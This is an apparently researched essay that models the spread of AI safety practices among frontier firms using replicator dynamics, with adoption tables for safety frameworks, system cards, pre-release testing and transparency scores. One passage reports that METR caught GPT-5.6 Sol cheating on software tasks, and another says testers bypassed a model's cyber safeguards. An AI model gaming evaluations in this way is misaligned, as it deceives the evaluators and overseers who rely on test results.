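# Replicator dynamics as a model of which AI deployment practices spread across firms

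## The practices, the firms and the equation

Replicator dynamics is an equation from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread through a population when the more successful ones gain followers. Biologists first used it to model conflicts between animals. Economists and social scientists later applied it to behaviour that people and organisations learn from one another. AI developers are a plausible case for it because they compete for the same customers and can read a good deal of what their rivals do about safety in published documents. The question is which safety practices firms adopt and which they drop as they compete.

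A practice here means something that a firm does or publishes when it deploys AI and that another firm could copy. The adoption share of a practice, written x, is the fraction of firms that follow it at a given time, or the fraction of the market those firms hold. Its payoff is whatever makes firms more likely to keep it and copy it: profit, speed, reputation and legal safety.

### Four practices and twenty firms

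A danger evaluation before release tests whether a new model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company ran uplift trials, which measure how much a novice gains from access to the model, and tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

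A firm that practises staged release gives a model first to a few users, or in a weaker form, and then widens access in steps. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to a restricted set of partners, reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare for a model so good at security research, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group in June, and Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Argon. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported on 30 September that the first testers were a very limited group working on cyber defence, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced general access on 13 October. Anthropic has also released a model in a weaker form. According to its *Claude Mythos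 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and only vetted organisations get Mythos.

Three rivals restricted a release within six months, which may reflect government pressure as well as copying. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI acted at the Trump administration's request and that the company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. In the model, this kind of pressure affects the payoff through legal safety.

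A model card is a document that a firm issues with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits. A system card is a longer version for frontier models, the most capable of their day. These cards do not always cover the products that a firm builds on the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed thirty AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and found that only four had a card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

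The last of the four practices is the safety framework, a company's published policy on testing for severe risks and on what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these documents as plans to evaluate, monitor and control the most advanced models before and during deployment. It notes that they differ in where they set risk thresholds, how often the firm tests and what it promises to do afterwards. Most contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the firm must add protection. Many also state when the firm would stop deploying or developing a model.

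Firms often rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Counting all these versions as one practice is convenient, but it hides hollow adoption, where a firm keeps the name or the document but weakens or drops what the practice requires.

The firms are the twenty that have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge to publish a safety framework for frontier AI. Sixteen signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four joined later. METR counted twelve that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation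 Institute, Zhipu AI, IBM, which has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which has published a framework for on-device AI.

This sample is skewed toward cooperative firms, because every firm in it has made a public commitment. Firms that never signed one may behave differently. For example, Moonshot AI, which is not on the list, tied for last in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, with information on one of eight safety fields.

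### The equation

Suppose that firms choose among several options, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One option might be to publish no framework, another to publish a strict one, a third to publish a loose one. The replicator equation for option i is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of firms that follow option i, and t is time in years. The left side, dxᵢ/dt, is the rate at which that share changes. The payoff of option i is πᵢ, and π̄ is the average payoff over all options, weighted by their shares. An option gains share when its payoff is above the average and loses share when its payoff is below it. The factor xᵢ makes the change proportional to the share of firms already following the option.

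Because the equation compares each practice's payoff with the average across all firms, a practice can be better than doing nothing and still lose share. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that 40% of firms have no framework (payoff 0), 30% have a strict one (0.2) and 30% have a loose one (0.5). The average payoff is then 0.21. The strict framework has a higher payoff than no framework, but its share changes by 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.21) = −0.003 a year, a slight fall, because the loose framework raises the average above 0.2.

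Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived the equation by assuming exponential growth. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals that follow option i, out of a total N, and let it grow at the rate rᵢ, so that dnᵢ/dt = rᵢnᵢ. The total then grows at the average rate r̄, and differentiating the share xᵢ = nᵢ/N gives dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The payoff is then taken to be the growth rate, so its unit is "per year". A sum of money or a gain in reputation has to be converted into a rate of spread before it can go into the equation.

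Taylor and Jonker began with two ways a successful option can become more common: individuals switch to it, or those who use it leave more descendants who behave as they did. Among AI companies, which have no offspring, the first corresponds to imitation and the second, loosely, to the faster growth of firms that follow the practice. The equation still applies when the number of firms hardly changes, because it depends only on differences between payoffs. Subtracting the average from every payoff keeps the total constant without changing the equation.

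With two options, following a practice or not, the equation becomes simpler. Write x for the share that follows it, π₁ for the payoff of those firms and π₀ for the payoff of the rest. The average is xπ₁ + (1 − x)π₀, and subtracting it from π₁ leaves (1 − x)(π₁ − π₀). Hence

dx/dt = x (1 − x) × (π₁ − π₀)

The difference π₁ − π₀ is the payoff gap. The product x(1 − x) is largest when half the firms follow the practice and shrinks towards zero as x approaches 0 or 1. This produces the S-shaped curve familiar from the spread of new products. The product can be read as a measure of the opportunity to copy, since copying needs a firm that has the practice and a firm that lacks it, and such pairs are most common when firms are evenly split.

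### A worked example

The equation is easiest to handle in terms of odds, the number of adopters for each non-adopter, x/(1 − x). Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) gives

d/dt ln[x/(1 − x)] = π₁ − π₀

so the logarithm of the odds changes at a speed equal to the payoff gap. If the gap is constant, the odds multiply by the same factor every year.

If 25% of firms follow a practice, the odds that a firm follows it start at one to three. With a gap of 0.5 a year, those odds are multiplied each year by e to the power 0.5, about 1.65.

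| Year | Odds | Adoption share | Firms out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 25% | 5 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 35% | about 7 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 48% | 9 or 10 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 60% | 12 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 71% | about 14 |

If the gap were −0.5 a year instead, the same practice would shrink from 25% of firms to about 4% in four years, which is one firm or none out of twenty. Change is slow when a practice is rare or nearly universal, whether it is spreading or shrinking. At a gap of 0.5 a year, a practice takes almost twelve years to go from 5% to 95%.

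The gap can also be estimated from observed changes in adoption. If a practice rises from 25% to 50% in two years, its odds have tripled, so the average gap was ln 3 divided by 2, or about 0.55. Two dated counts therefore give a rough estimate of how strongly a practice was favoured, but they are not enough to determine the cause.

The last column of the table shows how coarse the real case is. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that the standard equation describes a very large population without structure. Shares move smoothly in such a population, but among twenty firms a single decision shifts the share by five percentage points. The curve is therefore at best a tendency, and the recorded shares will jump around it.

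### Why nothing spreads from zero

When x = 0, the right side of the equation is zero however large the payoff gap, so if no firm follows a practice, none ever will. This is because the derivation assumes that every new follower is a copy or offspring of an existing one. Traulsen and Hauert call such dynamics non-innovative, meaning that an option that dies out never reappears. They contrast these dynamics with models in which individuals work out the best reply to the current situation, even if nobody is using it yet.

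This limit matters for AI firms because the idea of a safety framework came from outside the group of twenty. METR introduced it in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Replicator dynamics can describe what happened after that date, but it can't explain the first adoption, which has to be entered as a starting condition.

The same holds at x = 1, where the factor 1 − x is zero. A practice that every firm follows stays universal even if firms would gain by dropping it, because there is no firm without it to copy. In reality some firm will eventually drop the practice, out of haste or under new management, and other firms may then copy it.

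### Stable practices and tipping points

A stable practice is one that a few deviating firms cannot displace once nearly all firms follow it. The idea goes back to the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, and Taylor and Jonker give it an exact form. A state is evolutionarily stable if, when a small fraction of the population switches to something else, the switchers earn less on average than those who stayed. Taylor and Jonker prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a population in such a state returns to it after a small disturbance. With only two options, any state the population returns to also meets this definition, but with three or more it may not, which is one reason to treat each practice as a yes-or-no choice where the record allows it.

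So far the payoff gap has been a constant. In most cases it will depend on how many other firms follow the practice. Traulsen and Hauert set this out with four numbers. When two firms compete for the same customer, let an adopter earn a against another adopter and b against a non-adopter; let a non-adopter earn c against an adopter and d against another non-adopter. If firms meet at random, the gap is

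π₁ − π₀ = (a − b − c + d) x + (b − d)

This is a straight line, running from b − d when almost no firm has the practice to a − c when almost all do. The signs of those two values determine where the resting points are stable. In the sketch below, the left edge is zero adoption and the right edge full adoption. Arrows show which way the share moves, a filled circle marks a resting point to which it returns after a small disturbance, and an open circle marks one that it leaves.

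```
Pays at every share       ○ > > > > > > > > > ●
Costs at every share      ● < < < < < < < < < ○
Tipping point at 40%      ● < < < ○ > > > > > ●
Lasting mixture at 60%    ○ > > > > > ● < < < ○
```

In the first case, both end values are positive, so the practice spreads from any starting share above zero and is stable once it has spread. In the second case, both are negative, and even a practice that all firms follow disappears once one firm drops it.

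The third case has a tipping point, an adoption share above which a practice spreads and below which it dies out. System cards could plausibly work like this. While no rival publishes one, a card costs time and hands material to critics. Once most rivals do, a business customer may ask why this supplier has none. Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.1, c = 0.2 and d = 0.5. The gap is then −0.4 at the left edge and +0.6 at the right, and it crosses zero at

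(d − b)/(a − b − c + d) = 0.4/1.0 = 40%

or eight firms out of twenty. With nine adopters the practice creeps upwards, and with seven it creeps down. Both full adoption and zero adoption are stable here, and history decides which one the industry reaches. A lone pioneer, at 5%, fails. A joint pledge can succeed where the pioneer could not, if enough signatories keep it, because it moves many firms across the threshold at once; the sixteen signatures at Seoul are at least the right kind of event. The same numbers also limit what stability promises. Starting from full adoption, the practice would recover after eleven firms had left it together, but not after thirteen.

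In the fourth case, adopters do better than non-adopters when the practice is rare and worse when it is common. For example, a careful release might win a firm attention only as long as few others do the same. If the gap falls linearly from +0.3 to −0.2 as the share of adopters rises from zero to 100%, the share settles at 60%, and adopters and non-adopters coexist indefinitely. In the neutral case, the gap is zero at every share, so the share stays where it starts.

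### What "fit" means

Evolutionary game theorists often use "fitness" for what this account calls "payoff". A fit practice is one that firms keep and copy. It doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, and the practices that die out aren't always bad. Harm to people outside the industry affects the payoff only to the extent that it affects the firm, for example through a lawsuit or lost customers.

Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, summarises a model of AI development in which the practice that spreads is not always the one that is best for the group. Teams race towards a prize, and each either follows safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them, which is faster but risks disaster. When the risk is high enough, following precautions is best for the teams as a group and also spreads. When the risk is low, the same is true of skipping them. At intermediate levels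 of risk, the teams would be better off collectively if all followed precautions, but skipping them spreads anyway.

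## Recording adoption of published documents

Applying the replicator equation to AI firms requires knowing the share of firms that had adopted a practice at several dates. Publishing a document is the easiest kind of practice to count, because anyone can check whether a firm has done it and usually when. The share still depends heavily on which firms are counted and what qualifies as the document.

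### Rules for an adoption table

An adoption table works best with one row per event instead of one per firm. Each row records the firm, the practice, the date, the page cited as evidence and the type of event (start, revision or lapse). A firm counts towards a practice's adoption share from the date it starts the practice until the date it lets the practice lapse.

Choosing the firms before looking at what they have published is safest, because otherwise firms that attract attention by publishing will be overrepresented. The twenty Seoul signatories meet this condition only in part, because they had all promised to publish.

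A safety framework can reasonably be defined as a document in which a firm names the severe risks of its own models, explains how it will assess them and commits itself to some response. By that standard, neither IBM's summary nor Samsung's on-device framework counts, and METR leaves both out of its twelve. Anyone recording adoption also has to decide whether drafts count, because OpenAI labelled its first framework a beta and xAI labelled its first a draft. Excluding drafts reduces the number of firms with a framework at the end of March 2025 from twelve to ten.

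Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, used a good procedure for establishing dates when collecting the public versions of all twelve firms' frameworks. Zhu started with the firms' own framework pages and version histories, then went to their announcements, and then to old captures in the Internet Archive. Zhu used third-party lists only to find candidates. Zhu also stored a copy of each file, which mattered because in nine cases a firm had replaced a file with a changed text under the same address or version label. Most of the changes were trivial, but someone who had saved only the link could not have known that.

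A few real entries show how the rules work. The dates are Zhu's.

| Firm | Document | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | 10 Feb 2025 | Start, marked as a draft |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 Aug 2025 | Revision |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 Dec 2025 | Companion document |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 7 Apr 2026 | Revision under a new name |
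| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Companion document |

A companion document is one that a firm adds to a framework it already has. Anthropic wrote one to meet a new California law, as it explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Counting that document as a second adoption would inflate the total number of adoptions.

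Lapses are harder to record than starts, because firms seldom announce them. A framework stays on a website until somebody removes it, so a table that records only whether the document exists will show the share of firms with one rising or staying flat. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have never issued a second labelled version, and Magic's policy dates from July 2024. These firms may still follow their frameworks, or they may have stopped thinking about them. The table could also record when each firm last reported test results under its framework, and mark the practice as dormant after a fixed period, such as eighteen months. It needs a separate column for whether a revised framework is as strict as the earlier version.

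Missing evidence also needs a code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* uses "none found" where its researchers found no public information, "none" where they confirmed that something was absent, and "not applicable" where the question didn't apply. Merging the first two would record a failed search as confirmed non-adoption. A second researcher checked all 1,350 entries in the index, and the team settled 37 disagreements.

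### Safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

By these rules, with drafts included, the twelve firms started on the following dates, again from Zhu's list.

| Date | Firm | Total | Share of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Sep 2023 | Anthropic | 1 | 5% |
| 18 Dec 2023 | OpenAI | 2 | 10% |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 | 15% |
| 17 Jun 2024 | Naver | 4 | 20% |
| 2 Jul 2024 | Magic | 5 | 25% |
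| 3 Feb 2025 | Meta | 6 | 30% |
| 6 Feb 2025 | G42 | 7 | 35% |
| 8 Feb 2025 | Microsoft | 8 | 40% |
| 9 Feb 2025 | Amazon | 9 | 45% |
| 10 Feb 2025 | xAI | 10 | 50% |
| 11 Feb 2025 | Cohere | 11 | 55% |
| 17 Feb 2025 | NVIDIA | 12 | 60% |

The first three firms published before the Seoul summit. Two more followed within weeks, and no others published for the next seven months. Seven firms then published within fifteen days in February 2025, which looks more like a response to a shared deadline than gradual copying. The total of twelve agrees with a count in the November 2025 update of the International AI Safety Report. According to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), the number of firms with frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least twelve.

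The share among the signatories appears not to have changed since then. Zhu's collection of September 2026 still covers the same twelve firms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework at Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu AI, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies were already among the eight signatories missing from METR's count.

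The estimated payoff gap also depends heavily on the period chosen. From July 2024 to mid-February 2025, the odds of adoption rose by a factor of 4.5, from 5 adopters against 15 non-adopters to 12 against 8, which implies a gap of about 2.4 a year. Measured over the calendar year 2025, the same rise implies a gap of 1.5 a year. From March 2025 to September 2026, the estimate is zero. The record has two flat stretches with a jump between them, rather than the smooth S-shaped curve that a constant gap would have produced.

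The newest framework comes from DeepSeek, which is outside the group. The company published a risk management policy on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three tiers.

Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek's policy assigns models to tiers according to how they compare with rivals. The lowest tier contains models that are less capable, in the relevant area of risk, than the strongest open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. An ethics committee must approve any release of the weights of models in the two higher tiers. DeepSeek published only a summary of the policy, but the summary names the risks, the assessment and the response, so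 it meets the definition of a framework. This brings the number of firms with a framework to thirteen worldwide, while the number among the signatories remains twelve.

### How the denominator changes the share

The same thirteen firms can be a large majority or a small minority of an industry, depending on which firms the industry is taken to include. One alternative group is the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute chose for its index, mainly for the capability of their models. Another is the nine leading Chinese developers that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026): Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. None of these nine is among Zhu's twelve, so only DeepSeek counts as an adopter.

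| Firms in the table | With a framework, December 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 firms in the AI Safety Index | 6 | 67% |
| 20 Seoul signatories | 12 | 60% |
| Signatories plus the Chinese firms (27) | 13 | 48% |
| 9 Chinese firms | 1 | 11% |

In a group of nine, one decision moves the share by eleven points. Before DeepSeek published, the first row stood at 56%.

Adoption shares can also change because the group of firms grows. When Google DeepMind's framework appeared in May 2024, three of the sixteen original signatories had one, or 19%. Measured against the eventual twenty, the share is 15%. Adding four firms without frameworks to a table lowers the share even though no firm has dropped its framework. The simplest protection is to use one list of firms for every year and recalculate earlier shares from it.

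Counting firms equally also suits a model of imitation better than one of market selection. A test of whether firms with frameworks are growing faster than the rest should weight each firm by its revenue or users, so OpenAI would count far more than Magic.

A stricter definition similarly lowers the share. In December 2025, METR checked which elements each of the twelve frameworks contained. All twelve included measures to protect deployed models from misuse. Nine set capability thresholds, so requiring thresholds would lower the share of signatories to 45%. Requiring conditions for halting development, which eight frameworks stated, would lower it to 40%. Requiring a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, which seven made, would lower it to 35%.

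Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve documents more finely, on 65 criteria, and found even wider differences. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by any of its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median. So most signatories have a framework, but the best parts of the existing frameworks have spread much less.

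### Model cards and system cards

Researchers proposed the model card in 2019, modeling it on food and electronics labels, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). Liang and colleagues later examined 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhu cites their study as evidence that developers fill in the template unevenly. A table of cards therefore needs at least two columns, one for whether the card exists and one for which sections have content.

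The AI Downside describes the system card as standard practice at every major lab. Its example of a good one is OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts. Adoption looks much lower when the count covers safety results instead of cards, and Chinese firms instead of American ones. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and some disclosure but no result it could match for the other 13. The companies may have run tests without publishing them, as China Economic Review notes.

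These figures count releases, while the framework figures count firms. A firm that published a result for only one of its hundred models would count as a full adopter in a table of firms, but its adoption rate in a table of releases would be 1%. Releases are the better unit for cards because a firm has to decide whether to publish one each time it releases a model. Counting releases also shows when a firm documents one model but not the next, and so has dropped the practice at least temporarily.

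A table of releases can also record whether results were published late. Of the 31 Chinese releases with a matched result, nine had it at or before launch. The other 22, about seven in ten, had it later, when customers had already begun to choose. If buyers' reactions contribute to a card's payoff, late and punctual cards should have different payoffs.

Some recent American system cards were published without material that the firm had promised. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four kinds of danger. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no such tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, complained about the omission.

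The cards do report tests under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and place Astra in its highest category for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control, one of the four dangers in the new one. OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The adoption table counts all three releases as having a system card. The missing tiers belong in another column, which compares each card with what the firm said it would contain. Without that column, the table would show unbroken adoption at OpenAI, and nobody could use it later to look for hollow adoption.

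### Documents for AI agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* records only information about the agent itself, not what a firm publishes about the underlying model. Its researchers began with 95 candidates and kept the 30 that were open to the public, worked for general tasks, and had either a large following or an important developer. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from public sources up to 31 December 2025. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

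The researchers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Gaps were far more common in safety, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. There were published, agent-specific safety evaluations for four agents, the ones with cards of their own.

Four of the thirty agents, or 13%, have this documentation. All four are among the thirteen agents that the AI Agent Index website lists as having the highest levels of autonomy, so the share within that group is 31%. The second figure is more useful for asking whether documentation spreads among the systems that pose the greatest dangers. The four agents come from three firms, because OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Agent and Codex. A table of firms would therefore show three adopters, the same three companies that published the first safety frameworks.

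### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed series on disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. A foundation model is a large model that many products can be built on. The index gives a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information that it makes public. These cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its risks; and its distribution and effects after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how all three editions worked.

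| Edition | Firms scored | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public material that the researchers collected | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the firms submitted | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 firms, the researchers' own search for 6 | 41 |

The average rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, but neither change is a reliable measure of adoption. In 2024 the researchers began asking firms for reports, and the average firm's report disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this. The firms became more open, but they were answering a questionnaire, so the rise is not evidence that they were copying each other.

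Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators for the first time. It added indicators on data acquisition, model use and monitoring, and raised the standard for several others, so a firm that disclosed exactly what it had the year before could lose points. Fewer firms also took part, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%.

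The set of firms also changed, as Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney entered with scores of 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop from 58. This is another instance of the denominator problem, though commentators often quote the series as a single decline.

Comparing the same firm in two years removes that effect, though the new indicators still affect the comparison. Of the nine firms scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* records Meta's fall from 60 to 31. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved significantly, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. Among the six firms that appear in all three editions,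 Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to the bottom two places in 2025.

Individual disclosures give the firmest evidence that a firm has stopped following a practice. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not, and no change in scoring can explain that difference. Tracking a few such items from year to year would therefore record adoption better than putting the index's total scores into the replicator equation.

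Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all landed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these firms want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. If so, disclosing more would raise a firm's payoff only until the firm roughly matched its rivals. The ranking fits this idea but can't establish it, since the five firms could have ended up in the middle for different reasons.

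The top three firms in the ranking, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and all of them sell mainly to businesses. The bottom three, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 15. Stanford HAI concludes from this gap that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. The simple replicator equation gives a practice the same payoff for every firm that follows it. A model with separate payoffs for firms that sell to businesses and firms that sell to consumers would probably fit transparency better.

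## Recording adoption of testing before release and staged release

Testing a model for dangers and releasing it in stages both take time, and rivals can win customers in the meantime. A firm can publish a safety framework without delaying a launch. If competition drives out safety practices, it should therefore drive out testing and staged release early, so their adoption record is a harder test of whether safety practices can survive competition. That record is also harder to compile, because outsiders rarely see a firm's tests, though they can read its published framework.

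### How to code a test

An adoption table needs to record when each test took place, who did it, what access they had and whether the result could have delayed the launch. A "yes" under "tested before release" could mean that a firm's own staff spent an afternoon with the model, or that a government institute had it for three weeks.

"Before release" is ambiguous because staff often use a new model widely before customers get it. Some dangers, such as a model sabotaging research, can arise during this internal use. Meta and OpenAI both tested models before public release, but their answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey show different timing. Meta reported that outside testers finished testing Muse Spark before broad internal use began, while OpenAI reported that they finished testing GPT-5.5 after broad internal use had begun. The entry should also name the version tested,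 since Google DeepMind made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final tests.

Who tests a model matters because a firm may pay the testers or control what they publish. OpenAI told the institute that it had no financial ties to METR or to the British and American government institutes, apart from giving them free use of its models. OpenAI offers to pay outside testers and says that payment never depends on the result, but testers need its approval to publish their pre-release findings.

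Testers' access to a model determines what they can measure. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Google DeepMind switched off the relevant filters. With this access, testers can learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed, while testers with only the ordinary product mainly learn how well the safeguards hold.

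Whether a test could have delayed the launch is the hardest thing to establish, since firms seldom announce a launch date that they later miss. Visible effects are easier to code, and recent cases differ widely:

- **Delay.** OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model might reach its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
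- **Stronger safeguards.** The UK AI Security Institute found ways to bypass GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release, as Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* recounts.
- **No visible effect.** METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting such behaviour, and the general release went ahead.

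A test that had no visible effect on a launch might still have stopped it if the result had been different. Coders can fairly record such cases as "unknown" unless the firm has a written rule that makes the launch depend on the result.

### Who tests, and who lets others test

The Future of Life Institute's index gives the most comparable evidence because its researchers asked the same questions about one flagship model from each of nine firms. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

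| Firm and model | Dangers the firm reported testing for | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment, manipulation | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | The same, except manipulation | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK and US government institutes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All five | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
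| Meta, Muse Spark | The same, except manipulation | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and five others |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception and manipulation | None found |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None found | None found |

The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI models, SecureBio in biological risks and Irregular in cybersecurity. Z.ai gets "none" because it said in the survey that it had commissioned no outside tests, while the others published nothing about outside tests.

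Five of the nine firms reported danger tests, the same five that had a safety framework at the time. Adoption was lower for practices that gave outsiders more influence. Four firms let outsiders test before release, and none reported commissioning independent experts to check its safety evaluations and how it interpreted them.

METR's staff, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, though they did not have the final version. METR has since run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and in October 2026 it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In a table of releases, an assessment of a company needs its own row because it may not be tied to any launch.

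The clearest lapse is in uplift trials, which Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. The institute found no mention of a randomised trial by OpenAI since GPT-5. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions none, although an earlier Gemini model had been part of a laboratory trial. These trials need human volunteers and take longer than automated tests, so a hurried firm might naturally cut them. Anthropic may have had a more innocent reason to skip them for Opus 4.7, which was less capable than the Mythos Preview model it had already built. A table that recorded only whether a firm ran danger tests would not show the change.

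### How long testers get

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, after allowing several months for earlier ones. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said that the longest continuous access any outside tester had received was between two and three weeks. These figures don't establish that testing time recovered, because the newspaper described how little time some testers had, while the survey asked about the tester who had the most. Measuring a trend would require the table to include the first and last day of each tester's access, which firms seldom publish.

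Calendar time also understates effort when machines do the testing. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes several weeks of looking for weaknesses, including automated attacks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a common AI chip. A firm can therefore test for fewer days and still put more effort into testing, although automation doesn't replace uplift trials or give outsiders more time.

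### What the work on auditing finds

In their proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When a firm grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A firm with that much influence can adopt outside testing with little risk of delaying its launch.

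Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend the second for the leading firms in the near term. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Even the best entries in the "outside testers" column of an adoption table therefore represent a weak form of the practice.

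An Illinois statute passed in 2026 may change this. According to the Future of Life Institute, it will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the firm and will check whether the firm complied with its duties under the law, including those on its safety framework.

### Staged release from GPT-2 to 2025

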